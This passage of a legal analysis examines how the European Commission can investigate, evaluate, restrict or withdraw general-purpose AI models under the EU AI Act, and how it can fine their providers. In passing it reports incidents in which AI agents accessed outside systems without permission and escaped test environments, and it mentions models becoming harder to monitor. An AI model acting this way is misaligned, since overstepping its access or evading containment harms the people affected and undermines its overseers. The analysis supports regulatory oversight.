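*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for more information in November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents means that the Commission still did not know how many there had been several months after the first ones became public.

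According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations were in preparation. These would be a step towards a possible fine, but the Commission does not need them to gather more evidence, because the implementing regulation allows it to request information and test models before it opens proceedings.

### Spotting an incomplete answer

A provider chooses what to include in its reply to an information request. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories include members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about how much computation was used in training or the results of safety tests.

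Until it can, officials have some simpler checks. They could ask a company to list every time its agents accessed outside systems without permission, and not reveal which incidents they already know about. If a list from OpenAI left out the RubyGems incident, officials would have good reason to doubt the rest of it. They could also ask how the company searched its logs, how far back the logs go and which agents they cover. A report of no other incidents is weak evidence if the company deleted the relevant logs after 30 days.

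Officials can also compare developers' replies. If four developers report dozens of minor escapes from test environments and a fifth reports none, the fifth may have better security, or it may have searched less thoroughly or used a narrower definition. Whistleblowers and outside researchers can help officials find out which explanation is right.

The request must specify what information the Commission wants, so the wording of its questions matters. If the Commission asks vaguely about a company's "security practices", the company can reply accurately and at length without providing anything useful. The Commission would find it hard to call that reply incomplete and would have to ask again.

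### Testing the model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office can do this to check compliance if the answers to its information requests are insufficient.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk. The Act allows this "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, which suggests that the AI Office can act without one, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes such evaluations as following an alert. The AI Office does not need to suspect a breach either, so it can test a model that seems dangerous even if the provider has followed every rule.

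To get access, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies what the provider must make available, by what technical means and by when. Under Article 2 of the implementing regulation, this can include:

- **The model through a programming interface.** This is the easiest kind of access to arrange, but testers who have only what customers have may be testing the provider's filters as much as the model.
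- **The weights.** With a copy of these, testers can retrain the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and see what it is capable of.
- **Source code.** This can show how the safeguards around the model work.
- **The hosting infrastructure.** Testers can check whether an intruder could steal the model, or whether the model could get out.
- **The system's state while it runs.** Testers can inspect and change this during a conversation, which may help if a model's written reasoning gives little away.

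The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and it is not limited to those levels. It can also set minimum connection speeds, which matter when testers need to run an agent thousands of times. Without them, a provider could grant access but make the connection too slow to use.

Providers may question whether the Commission's implementing regulation can let it demand access to model weights and hosting infrastructure. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of the Act but cannot add new powers, and Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission has a good argument for access to weights, because "including" makes source code an example and some dangerous capabilities are hard to assess without the weights. Access to the hosting infrastructure is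 more debatable, since it goes beyond the model to the provider's own computers. In each case, the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a demand for the weights to check a missing copyright policy would be hard to defend.

The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions and train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. But the same logs might help the provider notice someone stealing the weights. The regulation lets the Commission have logging switched off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so a sensible decision would keep the records needed to detect theft and hide the content of the tests.

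### Choosing outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also hire them under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with an AI company. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, because an expert who works for one provider might not be neutral about a competitor. Experts must declare their interests, protect confidential information and maintain suitable security.

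These rules could exclude some of the best candidates. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and many of those who are will have gained their experience by working with the companies that make them. The regulation requires the Commission to take such contracts into account but does not automatically disqualify evaluators who have had them, so the Commission can use its judgement about, say, a small testing contract that ended ten months ago.

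A provider can object to an expert, but the objection is a ground for ending the appointment only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This high standard makes it harder for a provider to delay an evaluation by challenging one expert after another.

### Who does the work

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in late July 2026, a Commission official told Tech Policy Press. Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. An earlier count by Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, gave similar numbers. The total is a poor guide to how many people can investigate a model, since the Office also does work unrelated to enforcement.

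The Commission has proposed 38 additional posts for enforcement, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Adding all of them to the compliance and safety teams, which together had 72 people, would bring the total to 110. Some of these people will have other duties, such as supervising AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stricter enforcement and helped to write the open letter, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph. Given its position, its estimate may be too high, but the gap between it and the proposed staffing is large.

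Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that also wants firm enforcement, told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. The copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies, and staff have to read all the replies.

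## Asking a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Once officials have evidence against a model, the Commission must decide what to ask of its provider. Article 93, in the European Commission's current text, allows three kinds of request where they are "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask the provider to:

- **(a)** take steps to comply with Article 53 (documentation, information for downstream firms, copyright and the training summary) or Article 54 (the authorised representative in the EU);
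- **(b)** reduce a systemic risk at EU level, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
- **(c)** restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask a provider to reduce a risk, but Article 93 states no such condition for asking the provider to take the model off the market, even though that is a harsher measure.

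### The missing Article 55

Point (a) leaves out Article 55, which sets extra duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security for models with systemic risk. If a company fails to report a serious incident involving such a model, the Commission cannot, on a literal reading, use point (a) to ask for the report. Point (b) does not help much either, because a late report hardly reduces a risk. Point (c) would allow the Commission to ask for a withdrawal, but that is far too harsh a response to a missing report.

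Commentators tend not to mention this gap. The Future of Life Institute and Christoph both describe Article 93 as letting the Commission ask providers to comply with their obligations, as if it covered all of them. Article 88 gives that reading some support, because it empowers the Commission to enforce the whole of Chapter V, including Article 55. Recital 164, which accompanies the European Union's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), also refers to enforcing "the obligations" through requests, without excluding any. But a court would probably hesitate to add Article 55 to the two articles that Article 93 names.

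Legislators may have left Article 55 out of point (a) on purpose, because point (b) already deals with systemic risks and requires the Commission to test the model first. This would explain why point (a) omits the duty to reduce risks, but not why it omits the duties on incident reporting and security, since officials can often tell that a report is late without testing the model.

The Commission can work around the gap by using an information request to demand the facts that the missing report should have contained, or by fining the provider directly for breaching Article 55. Point (a) does apply if the provider has no proper record of its tests, because Article 53 requires one. The gap is still inconvenient for the incidents of 2026, where the suspected failures concern risk assessment, security and reporting.

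### What counts as an evaluation

Point (b) requires an evaluation "in accordance with Article 92", meaning one carried out by the AI Office or by independent experts the Commission has appointed. No other evidence meets this condition. Even if a provider admitted in writing that its model helps users build biological weapons, the Commission would still have to evaluate the model before asking for better safeguards under point (b).

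The same applies to tests by other public bodies. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA's results could give the AI Office a good reason to investigate, but they would not allow it to use point (b) unless the tests formed part of an Article 92 evaluation.

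The evaluation has to raise a "substantiated concern", which requires less than proof that harm will occur but more than one odd transcript. If an agent broke out of a sealed test environment in 30 of 200 runs, that would probably be enough. Time is the bigger obstacle, because the Commission has to consult the AI Board and arrange access to the model before it can start testing.

### When the Commission can ask for a withdrawal

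Point (c) is so short that lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether it covers models without systemic risk, whether it requires an evaluation, and whether the provider must have broken a rule.

Point (c) of Article 93 probably covers models without systemic risk. Point (b) and the paragraph on commitments both mention systemic risk, so legislators could have limited point (c) to the most advanced models in the same way, but they did not. A provider could reply that recital 164 mentions "identified systemic risks" in the same sentence as withdrawal and recall, but the phrase most naturally describes only the risk-reduction measures that come just before it.

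This matters for smaller companies, including some of the more than 30 that received the Commission's questions about copyright. If one of them refused for years to publish a summary of its training data, the Commission could in principle ask it to withdraw its model, but the Commission would have to explain why a request under point (a), backed by a fine, had not been enough. A recall would be even harder to defend, because a developer's failure to publish a summary does not make the copies on people's computers more dangerous.

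Point (b) requires an evaluation and point (c) does not, so the wording again favours the Commission. A provider would argue, with some force, that if the Commission must test a model before asking for a better filter, it should also have to test it before asking for a recall. But there is a plausible reason for the difference. Officials need to understand what is wrong with a model to tell a company how to repair it, whereas they can sometimes see that supply should stop without knowing how to fix the problem. For example, if criminals stole a model's weights and a user published a reliable way to disable its safeguards, the Commission might not need months of tests to justify asking the provider to suspend downloads.

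An evaluation would still help the Commission show that a withdrawal was necessary. Doing without one would be sensible only if the other evidence was very strong or the danger was too urgent to wait for one.

The hardest of these questions is whether the provider must have broken a rule. Recital 164 presents restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce the obligations, which suggests that the provider must have failed to comply with one. But point (c) does not mention a breach, point (b) clearly allows the Commission to act on a risk alone, and a recital cannot override the wording of Article 93. The better argument is therefore that the Commission can act without a breach, though the recital weakens that argument.

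For the most advanced models, the dispute may matter only briefly. Suppose a provider tests its model carefully, but after release outside researchers find a way to make it give usable instructions for a weapon. The provider may not yet have broken any rule. If it learns of the problem and does nothing, it will soon breach its continuing duty under Article 55 to reduce systemic risks. For models released before August 2025, the dispute matters until August 2027, when their providers must comply with that duty.

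### Can a provider refuse a request?

The Commission "requests" a withdrawal, but the provider has to carry it out. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows it to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request. The Future of Life Institute points out that Article 93, unlike the articles on information and access, contains no express duty to comply. The institute instead finds that duty in Article 53(3), which requires providers to cooperate with the Commission.

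A request is therefore weaker than an order that makes further sales illegal from a certain date, but much stronger than advice. This raises the question of whether a provider can challenge the request in court immediately or has to refuse, wait for a fine and challenge the fine.

The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, IBM/Commission, Case 60/81 (11 November 1981)* (1981). In December 1980 the Commission told IBM that it had opened competition proceedings against it and sent it a statement of objections, which set out the Commission's case. IBM asked the Court to annul both the opening of proceedings and the statement. The Court held that IBM could challenge neither, because they were only preparatory steps towards a decision.

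Under this test, a company can challenge a document, whatever it is called, if it has binding legal effects that clearly change the company's legal position. The Court of First Instance later described this as settled case law. It added that in a procedure with several stages, a company can normally challenge only the measure that establishes the institution's final position.

The Commission could say that an Article 93 request is like the statement of objections sent to IBM, because it comes before any fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider again. The provider could then argue that the request was unlawful.

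However, the provider has a better argument based on how the judges distinguished IBM's statement of objections from another kind of notice. Under the competition rules of the time, companies that had notified an agreement to the Commission were protected from fines until the Commission sent them a notice ending that protection. The Court of Justice (1967) had allowed cement companies to challenge such a notice. The judges explained that the statement of objections was different because, although it made IBM aware that a fine was a real possibility, it neither removed any protection from fines nor required IBM to change how it sold its products.

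A withdrawal request seems closer to the cement companies' notice. Before the request, a provider that meets its duties can supply the model without risking a fine. Afterwards, it can be fined simply for continuing to supply it. The Commission's own argument in 1981 supports the same conclusion. The Commission told the Court that IBM could not sue because it did not have to choose between substantially changing its conduct and risking a fine. A provider that receives a withdrawal request does have to make that choice.

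A provider can probably challenge a formal request at once, though no court has ruled on this. If an official instead sends an informal letter saying the Commission would "welcome" a pause in sales, the provider probably has nothing to challenge, and the Commission would struggle to fine it for continuing to sell. Officials who want an enforceable measure should say plainly that they are using Article 93.

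### The provider's right to reply

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that sellers of ordinary goods have under Article 18 of the European Union's general law on market surveillance, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). These rights apply *mutatis mutandis*, meaning with whatever changes are needed to fit models.

Before making a request, the Commission must therefore give the provider an appropriate period, of at least ten working days, to respond. The request must state its exact grounds, the remedies available to the provider and the deadlines for using them. The requirement to state remedies is further evidence that a provider can go to court, since it would be odd to require the Commission to list remedies that did not exist.

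For example, if the Commission sent a draft request on Monday 7 December 2026, the ten working days would run from 8 to 21 December, and the Commission could make the request on 22 December at the earliest. Ten working days is the minimum, and a provider could reasonably say that it needs longer to answer a technical case for recalling a model from thousands of customers.

The Commission can act before hearing the provider if the matter is too urgent for a hearing, on grounds of health, safety or another public interest that the law protects. It must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Commission would find it hard to claim urgency after spending three months discussing the same risk with the provider.

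A provider may have less opportunity to defend itself against a withdrawal than against a fine, even though a withdrawal could cost it much more. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, a provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings and can ask to see the Commission's file. A provider that has received only a draft withdrawal request cannot use this right, because the regulation gives no access to the file before preliminary findings. It could instead invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right of access to their own file. The Commission would be wise to disclose its main test results with the draft, because the provider could otherwise argue that it had no real hearing.

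### Choosing a measure

The table lists the options roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | When it is suitable | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | The provider is cooperating and the problem can wait | It has no legal force |
| Request to comply | Documents, a copyright policy or an EU representative are missing | It does not expressly cover Article 55 |
| Request to reduce a risk | Better safeguards would make the model safe enough to keep | The Commission must evaluate the model first |
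| Restriction | The danger comes from certain users, functions or kinds of access | Users may find a way round the limits |
| Withdrawal | Ordinary use is dangerous and no narrower measure would work | Blameless customers lose the model, and copies remain in use |
| Recall | The copies that people already have are dangerous | It may be impossible to reach every copy |

EU law requires any measure to be proportionate, so the Commission should choose the least restrictive one that would work. A separate article of the same market surveillance law requires national authorities to take account of actual or potential harm when they use their powers (European Union, 2019). Article 94 does not extend that article to model providers, but the general principle still binds the Commission. The European Commission (2025) also promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" in its guidelines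 on models.

Although the process is staged, the Commission can ask for a withdrawal without first trying every milder option, as long as it explains why the milder measures would fail. For example, if a model has a dangerous capability and its weights are freely available, a dialogue about better filters would achieve nothing, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the filters.

The Commission has described this power as a last resort. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told a press briefing on 11 September 2026 that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", according to AFP, which Cornelißen quotes. A journalist had asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, and researchers published findings about the RubyGems attack the same day. Regnier also said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. The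 Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, so it was largely unclear which one it might act against.

Lawyers describe the power in similar terms. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reserves it for "serious cases", and Christoph calls it the most extreme of the measures. This seems right for recalling a widely used model. But Article 93 does not require an extreme case, and a restriction can be quite mild. The Commission might ask a provider to stop accepting new customers for a month, or to limit a model's hacking abilities to verified security researchers. If the Commission treats every restriction as extreme, it will lose one of its more useful options.

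A restriction can also protect companies that did nothing wrong from sudden disruption. If the Californian laboratory withdrew its model overnight, the Munich firm's hiring tool would stop working and the bank in Madrid would have to sort its job applications some other way. The Commission could instead ask the laboratory to refuse new customers at once and give existing ones two months to switch to another model. This would be reasonable for a less urgent problem, such as persistently missing documentation, but not if the model was helping people to carry out attacks.

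Some measures could count either as restrictions or as ways of reducing risk. Harshvardhan Pandit, the researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might limit a model's access to the internet until its provider has fixed the safety problems. The Commission seems to need an evaluation under point (b) if it asks a provider to turn off internet access to make the model safer. It can do without the evaluation if it instead asks the provider not to supply a version with internet access in the EU, because it can call this a restriction under point (c).

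A provider would object that the Commission was avoiding a safeguard by giving the measure a different label, and judges who put substance over form might agree. The Commission would be safer if it used point (c) to limit who can obtain the model and through which services, and evaluated the model before asking for changes to how it works.

### Dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure, but does not have to. The dialogue replaces the hearing only if the provider already knows which measure the Commission intends to request and why. Officials could hold both at once by sending the draft request at the start of the dialogue.

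During the dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can then make these commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can promise to change its behaviour and end a case without a formal finding that it broke the law.

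Commitments could suit both sides. The provider avoids such a finding and helps to write the terms. The Commission does not need to complete an evaluation first. It can also obtain better security or incident reporting, even though point (a) leaves out Article 55, if these measures address a systemic risk. But commitments cannot settle a case about copyright alone, because Article 93(3) covers only commitments about systemic risk.

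The Commission has already used a similar power under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In spring 2024, TikTok launched a rewards programme in its TikTok Lite app that gave users points for activities such as watching videos. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* (2024), the company had not carried out the risk assessment it was required to give the Commission before the launch. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April, and TikTok voluntarily suspended the programme soon afterwards.

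On 5 August, the Commission made binding TikTok's commitments to withdraw its Lite Rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch any other programme that circumvented the withdrawal (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). The case took 105 days. It was the first that the Commission closed under the Digital Services Act, and the first in which it accepted commitments under that law.

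A similar case could arise with an AI model. TikTok released a feature without properly assessing the risks, and the Commission got it off the market without a fine or a judgment. But TikTok gave up only one feature of a secondary app. An AI company asked to withdraw its best model could lose much of its income, so it would have more reason to resist and would be more likely to offer new safeguards than a permanent withdrawal.

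The AI Act is also less clear than the Digital Services Act about whether a company can be fined for breaking its commitments. *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, the version of the announcement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), explains that any breach of TikTok's commitments would immediately breach the Digital Services Act and could lead to fines. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but commitments are offered by the provider. The Commission could argue that its decision turns the offer into such a measure, and the provider could reply that a fine needs a clearer legal basis.

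The implementing regulation partly solves this problem. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings towards a fine if the provider breaks binding commitments, if it supplied false information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. For a broken promise, though, the Commission's safest course would be to formally request whatever the provider had promised. A refusal would then clearly be a ground for a fine, although the Commission would first have to give the provider ten working days to respond, unless the matter was urgent.

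The wording of the commitments needs as much care as their legal status. A vague promise to "strengthen monitoring of agents" would be almost impossible to enforce. Officials could more easily check whether a provider has kept a promise to stop any agent that contacts an outside system without permission, and to report each case to the AI Office within 24 hours.

### Switching to another model

Pandit considers restrictions on supply among the strongest tools in the Act, but their effect is limited because, as he points out, providers can switch models. The Commission could spend months preparing a withdrawal, only for the provider to replace the model in a day.

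The Commission defines a model broadly, so a provider cannot create a new one by renaming the old one or training it further. But if a request names only "version 4.1", the provider can comply by withdrawing version 4.1 and releasing version 4.2. The request should therefore identify the pre-training run and cover all versions that come from it.

Even this leaves some doubtful cases, such as *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new, usually smaller, model on the outputs of an existing one. The guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A provider might argue that its distilled model has its own pre-training run and so falls outside the request, even if the model has inherited the dangerous behaviour. The Commission should state whether the request covers distilled versions and, if it does, be ready to explain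 why they count as the same model.

A good request to withdraw a model would also:

- describe the dangerous behaviour precisely enough for others to test for it;
- cover every way of supplying the model in the EU, including the provider's own apps and other companies' cloud services;
- set a date for stopping each kind of supply;
- state what the provider must show before the model can return, including which tests it must pass and who will run them.

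None of this applies to a replacement model pre-trained from scratch. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask for the withdrawal of "the model", not of later models. A request that prohibited all future models until the Commission approved them would in effect impose a licence requirement, which the Act does not contain. The Commission can make a separate request about the replacement, but it needs evidence that the new model is dangerous too. It should ask for information about the replacement as soon as the provider mentions it, including the new model's results on the tests the old one failed.

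A commitment can go further, because the provider agrees to it. TikTok's second promise covered programmes that did not yet exist. An AI company could similarly promise not to release in the EU any model that breaks out of a specified test environment more than a specified number of times. This would work better than a promise not to release a "similar" model, which would invite arguments about what counts as similar.

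Pandit suggests checking whether companies keep the promises they made in the Code of Practice. Signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to introduce new safeguards when the risks are no longer acceptable. If one of them replaces a model after an incident, the AI Office can ask for the new risk assessment and see whether it explains what went wrong with the old model and why it should not happen again.

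## Urgent orders, fines and court review

A provider that receives a draft withdrawal request normally has at least ten working days to respond. If the provider then refuses to withdraw the model, the European Commission must follow a separate procedure to fine it. These steps are too slow if criminals are already using the model to attack hospitals. In July 2026 the Commission therefore included a faster power in its implementing regulation on investigating model providers.

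### Interim measures

An *interim measure* is an urgent temporary order that an authority makes before it has finally established an infringement. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to make such an order against a model provider if:

- there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers;
- the evidence so far points to an infringement of the Act (a *prima facie* finding);
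- the Commission has not yet opened proceedings towards a fine.

The order can prevent the provider from making the model available on the EU market. Because "making available" covers every commercial supply, not just the first, the Commission could stop sales of a model that has been out for a year. The wording would also cover a model about to launch, but the Commission would need evidence of an infringement, and lawyers dispute whether most of the duties apply before release.

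The Commission can order an interim measure only if there are signs of an infringement, but it can probably request a withdrawal under Article 93 because of a risk alone. It would therefore have to make an urgent request under Article 93 if a model were dangerous but its provider had broken no rule or had until August 2027 to comply.

*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) called it arbitrary to allow interim measures only before proceedings open, because investigations of complex models take time and a serious risk may appear halfway through. The Commission kept the limit anyway. The limit could soon matter because the Commission is reportedly preparing formal proceedings over the summer's incidents, and once it opens a case, it apparently can no longer use Article 5(3) for the same conduct. Before opening a case, officials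 should therefore decide whether they need an urgent order.

### Does the Commission really have this power?

Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act, the section on enforcement against model providers, do not mention interim measures, as Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act shows. The implementing regulation cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) as its legal basis. The first lets the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluating models, and the second lets it set arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine.

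Neither provision is a good basis for an order to stop selling a model. Such an order is not part of an evaluation, and it is hard to call it an arrangement for proceedings because the Commission can make it only before proceedings begin. The regulation's recitals explain the rules on evaluations, hearings, access to documents and time limits, but do not mention interim measures.

CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, objected to the power when the Commission consulted on a draft, and wanted Article 5(3) deleted. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) argues that the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance law provide for such measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot add to the powers in the law it implements. The association's members have an interest in weaker enforcement,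 but its legal objection is serious.

The Commission's best precedent is the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). Camera Care, a Belfast firm, complained in 1979 that the Swedish camera manufacturer Hasselblad had stopped supplying it, and asked the Commission for an interim order restoring supplies. The Commission replied that it had no legal basis for one because the competition regulation of the time did not mention interim measures. The Court held that the Commission did have the power to order them.

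The judges reasoned that the regulation allowed the Commission to order companies to end an infringement. This power might become "ineffectual or even illusory" if a company could cause irreparable damage while the Commission was still investigating. They concluded that the power to make a final decision included the power to take any interim steps indispensable to protecting that power.

The Commission could make the same argument about Article 93. Withdrawing a model achieves little if a million people download its weights while officials are preparing the withdrawal. On this view, the AI Act already implies a power to order interim measures, and Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation only makes that power explicit. It would then not matter that an implementing regulation cannot create new powers.

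A provider could reply, though not very convincingly, that the Court relied on a power to make binding *decisions*, which it contrasted with the Commission's power to issue recommendations. Article 93 uses the word "request" for the withdrawal of a model, but "by decision" when the Commission makes commitments binding. However, the recommendations were meant to persuade companies without legal enforcement, whereas the Commission can fine a provider for refusing an Article 93 request.

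The Commission would find it harder to show that interim measures are indispensable, because in urgent cases Article 94 already lets it request a withdrawal without first hearing the provider. Hasselblad lost with a similar argument in 1980, that the Commission could reach a final decision quickly. But before doing so, the Commission would have had to establish an infringement and hear Hasselblad. An urgent Article 93 request probably requires neither.

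EU legislative history also favours providers. After Camera Care, legislators wrote the power to order interim measures into the competition rules. They did the same in Article 70 of the Digital Services Act, and in April 2024 the Commission announced that it intended to use that power against TikTok Lite's rewards programme. The AI Act itself allows national authorities to take provisional measures against AI systems. Because legislators granted the power in these cases, its omission for models looks deliberate.

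Uuk defends Article 5(3) on the grounds that EU law recognises the precautionary principle and that harm from a faulty model can spread quickly through the products built on it. These are good reasons for the Commission to have the power, but they do not show that the Act grants it. In Camera Care, the judges accepted that interim measures were needed but still checked whether the regulation could accommodate them.

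No EU court has ruled on Article 5(3). The argument for an implied power is plausible but weaker than it was in 1980, mainly because the Commission already has a fast alternative. The deadline for challenging the implementing regulation directly has passed, but a provider that receives an interim order can still argue in court that Article 5(3) is invalid.

Article 101 lists the reasons for which the Commission can fine a model provider, and disobeying an interim order is not among them. To impose a fine for this, the Commission would have to argue that the provider had broken its general duty to cooperate. The Future of Life Institute thinks it highly plausible that Article 101 covers breaches of that duty, but no court has confirmed this. In an emergency, the Commission would therefore be safer making an urgent request under Article 93, which has a clear legal basis and an express penalty.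 It could also issue an interim order.

### What an interim order needs

Vesterdorf (2019), a former president of the EU's General Court, writes in *Revival of Commission Interim Measures?* that to impose interim measures in competition cases, the Commission must show that an infringement is more likely than not, but does not have to prove a "clear and flagrant" one. The Commission must also explain exactly what the risk is and why action cannot wait for a final decision.

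A court would probably expect something similar for AI models. A general statement that advanced models are dangerous would not be enough. The Commission would have a much better case if it had transcripts of a model giving working instructions for an attack, and evidence that people were following them and that the provider had known for weeks and done nothing. The provider's inaction would point to a breach of its duty to reduce systemic risks.

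The European Court of Justice also required interim measures to be temporary, to preserve the existing situation and to go no further than necessary. An order to stop new downloads for 30 days could meet these conditions, but an order to destroy the weights could not, because the provider would be unable to recover them if it later won. Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration, so the Commission should put an end date in the order.

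Model providers' hearing rights under the European Union's market surveillance law cover any "measure, decision or order", including an interim one. CCIA Europe's complaint that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard is therefore less serious than it seems.

The Commission has used such powers cautiously. Vesterdorf, writing in 2019, notes that it had not imposed interim measures in any competition case since 2001. He considers this restraint partly justified, because an urgent order can permanently damage a company that later turns out to have done nothing wrong.

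### How large a fine can be

Under Article 101, in the European Commission's current text, a fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The same ceiling applies whether it:

- broke the rules on models;
- ignored an information request or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
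- refused a measure requested under Article 93, such as a withdrawal;
- denied the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for failures to provide information or access, so a model provider that withholds documents from the Commission risks the full 3%. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for these failures. The figures may come from Article 99, which sets that ceiling for giving incorrect information to national authorities or notified bodies.

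The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of that is €15 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The rule could be severe for a small developer, whose maximum fine in the first row is 30% of its turnover. Article 99 caps fines for small companies at the *lower* of the two amounts, but this protection doesn't apply to fines under Article 101, so a small model provider has to rely on the Commission's duty to keep fines proportionate.

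When setting a fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code of Practice. Vesterdorf suggests that in competition cases the Commission could promise a lower fine to companies that stop the suspected conduct early. It could try the same with AI providers. A provider would then have a reason to suspend downloads voluntarily, and if it did, the Commission would not have to defend an interim order in court.

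### When paying is cheaper than leaving

A company might consider defying a withdrawal request and paying the fine. Whether this makes financial sense depends on its profits in the EU, but the maximum fine is based on its worldwide turnover.

Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €4 billion from the EU at a profit margin of 25%. The maximum fine of €600 million equals about seven months of its €1 billion annual EU profit, so paying would cost less than leaving the EU for a year. A second company has the same worldwide turnover but only €500 million in EU sales, at a margin of 20%. The same fine would equal six years of its €100 million annual EU profit, so it would do better to leave.

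However, a withdrawal request usually concerns one model and does not require the company to leave the EU. If the first company could replace the model within six weeks, complying would cost it about €115 million, much less than a maximum fine, even if all its EU profit depended on that model. A company is most tempted to refuse when it earns a lot in the EU and has no replacement ready.

Paying a fine also does not allow a company to keep supplying the model. If it continues, the Commission can probably fine it again for its conduct after the first decision. Two maximum fines a year would cost the first company €1.2 billion, more than it earns in the EU. But the Commission would have to complete the procedure each time, and a first fine might be well below the maximum. Refusing to comply could therefore be profitable if the Commission acts slowly or sets low fines.

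After a company leaves the EU, the Commission can still fine it for refusing a request while it was supplying the model there.

### Daily penalties

Many EU laws deal with continuing refusals through *periodic penalty payments*, which add up for each day a company fails to comply. Article 101 mentions such payments in a sentence about how to set the amount, and the implementing regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits. Neither text sets out the grounds, the procedure or a maximum, although the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, have express provisions on these payments. Uuk pointed out the gap when the regulation was still a draft and asked the Commission to fill it in the final version, but the Commission did not.

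The Commission therefore probably cannot impose daily penalties on a model provider. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act strengthen this conclusion. Legislators added detailed rules on periodic penalties to Article 75c, but only for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. They added no similar rules to Article 101.

Article 75c allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to about €2.7 million a day, which would reach €600 million after about seven months and keep rising. If that company's chatbot breaks the rules on AI systems, the AI Office can use these penalties to enforce its orders about the chatbot, but not to enforce a request to withdraw the model itself.

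### Before the Commission can impose a fine

The Commission must send the provider its *preliminary findings*, which set out the suspected infringement. The final regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to respond. The March 2026 draft had set a minimum of 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases.

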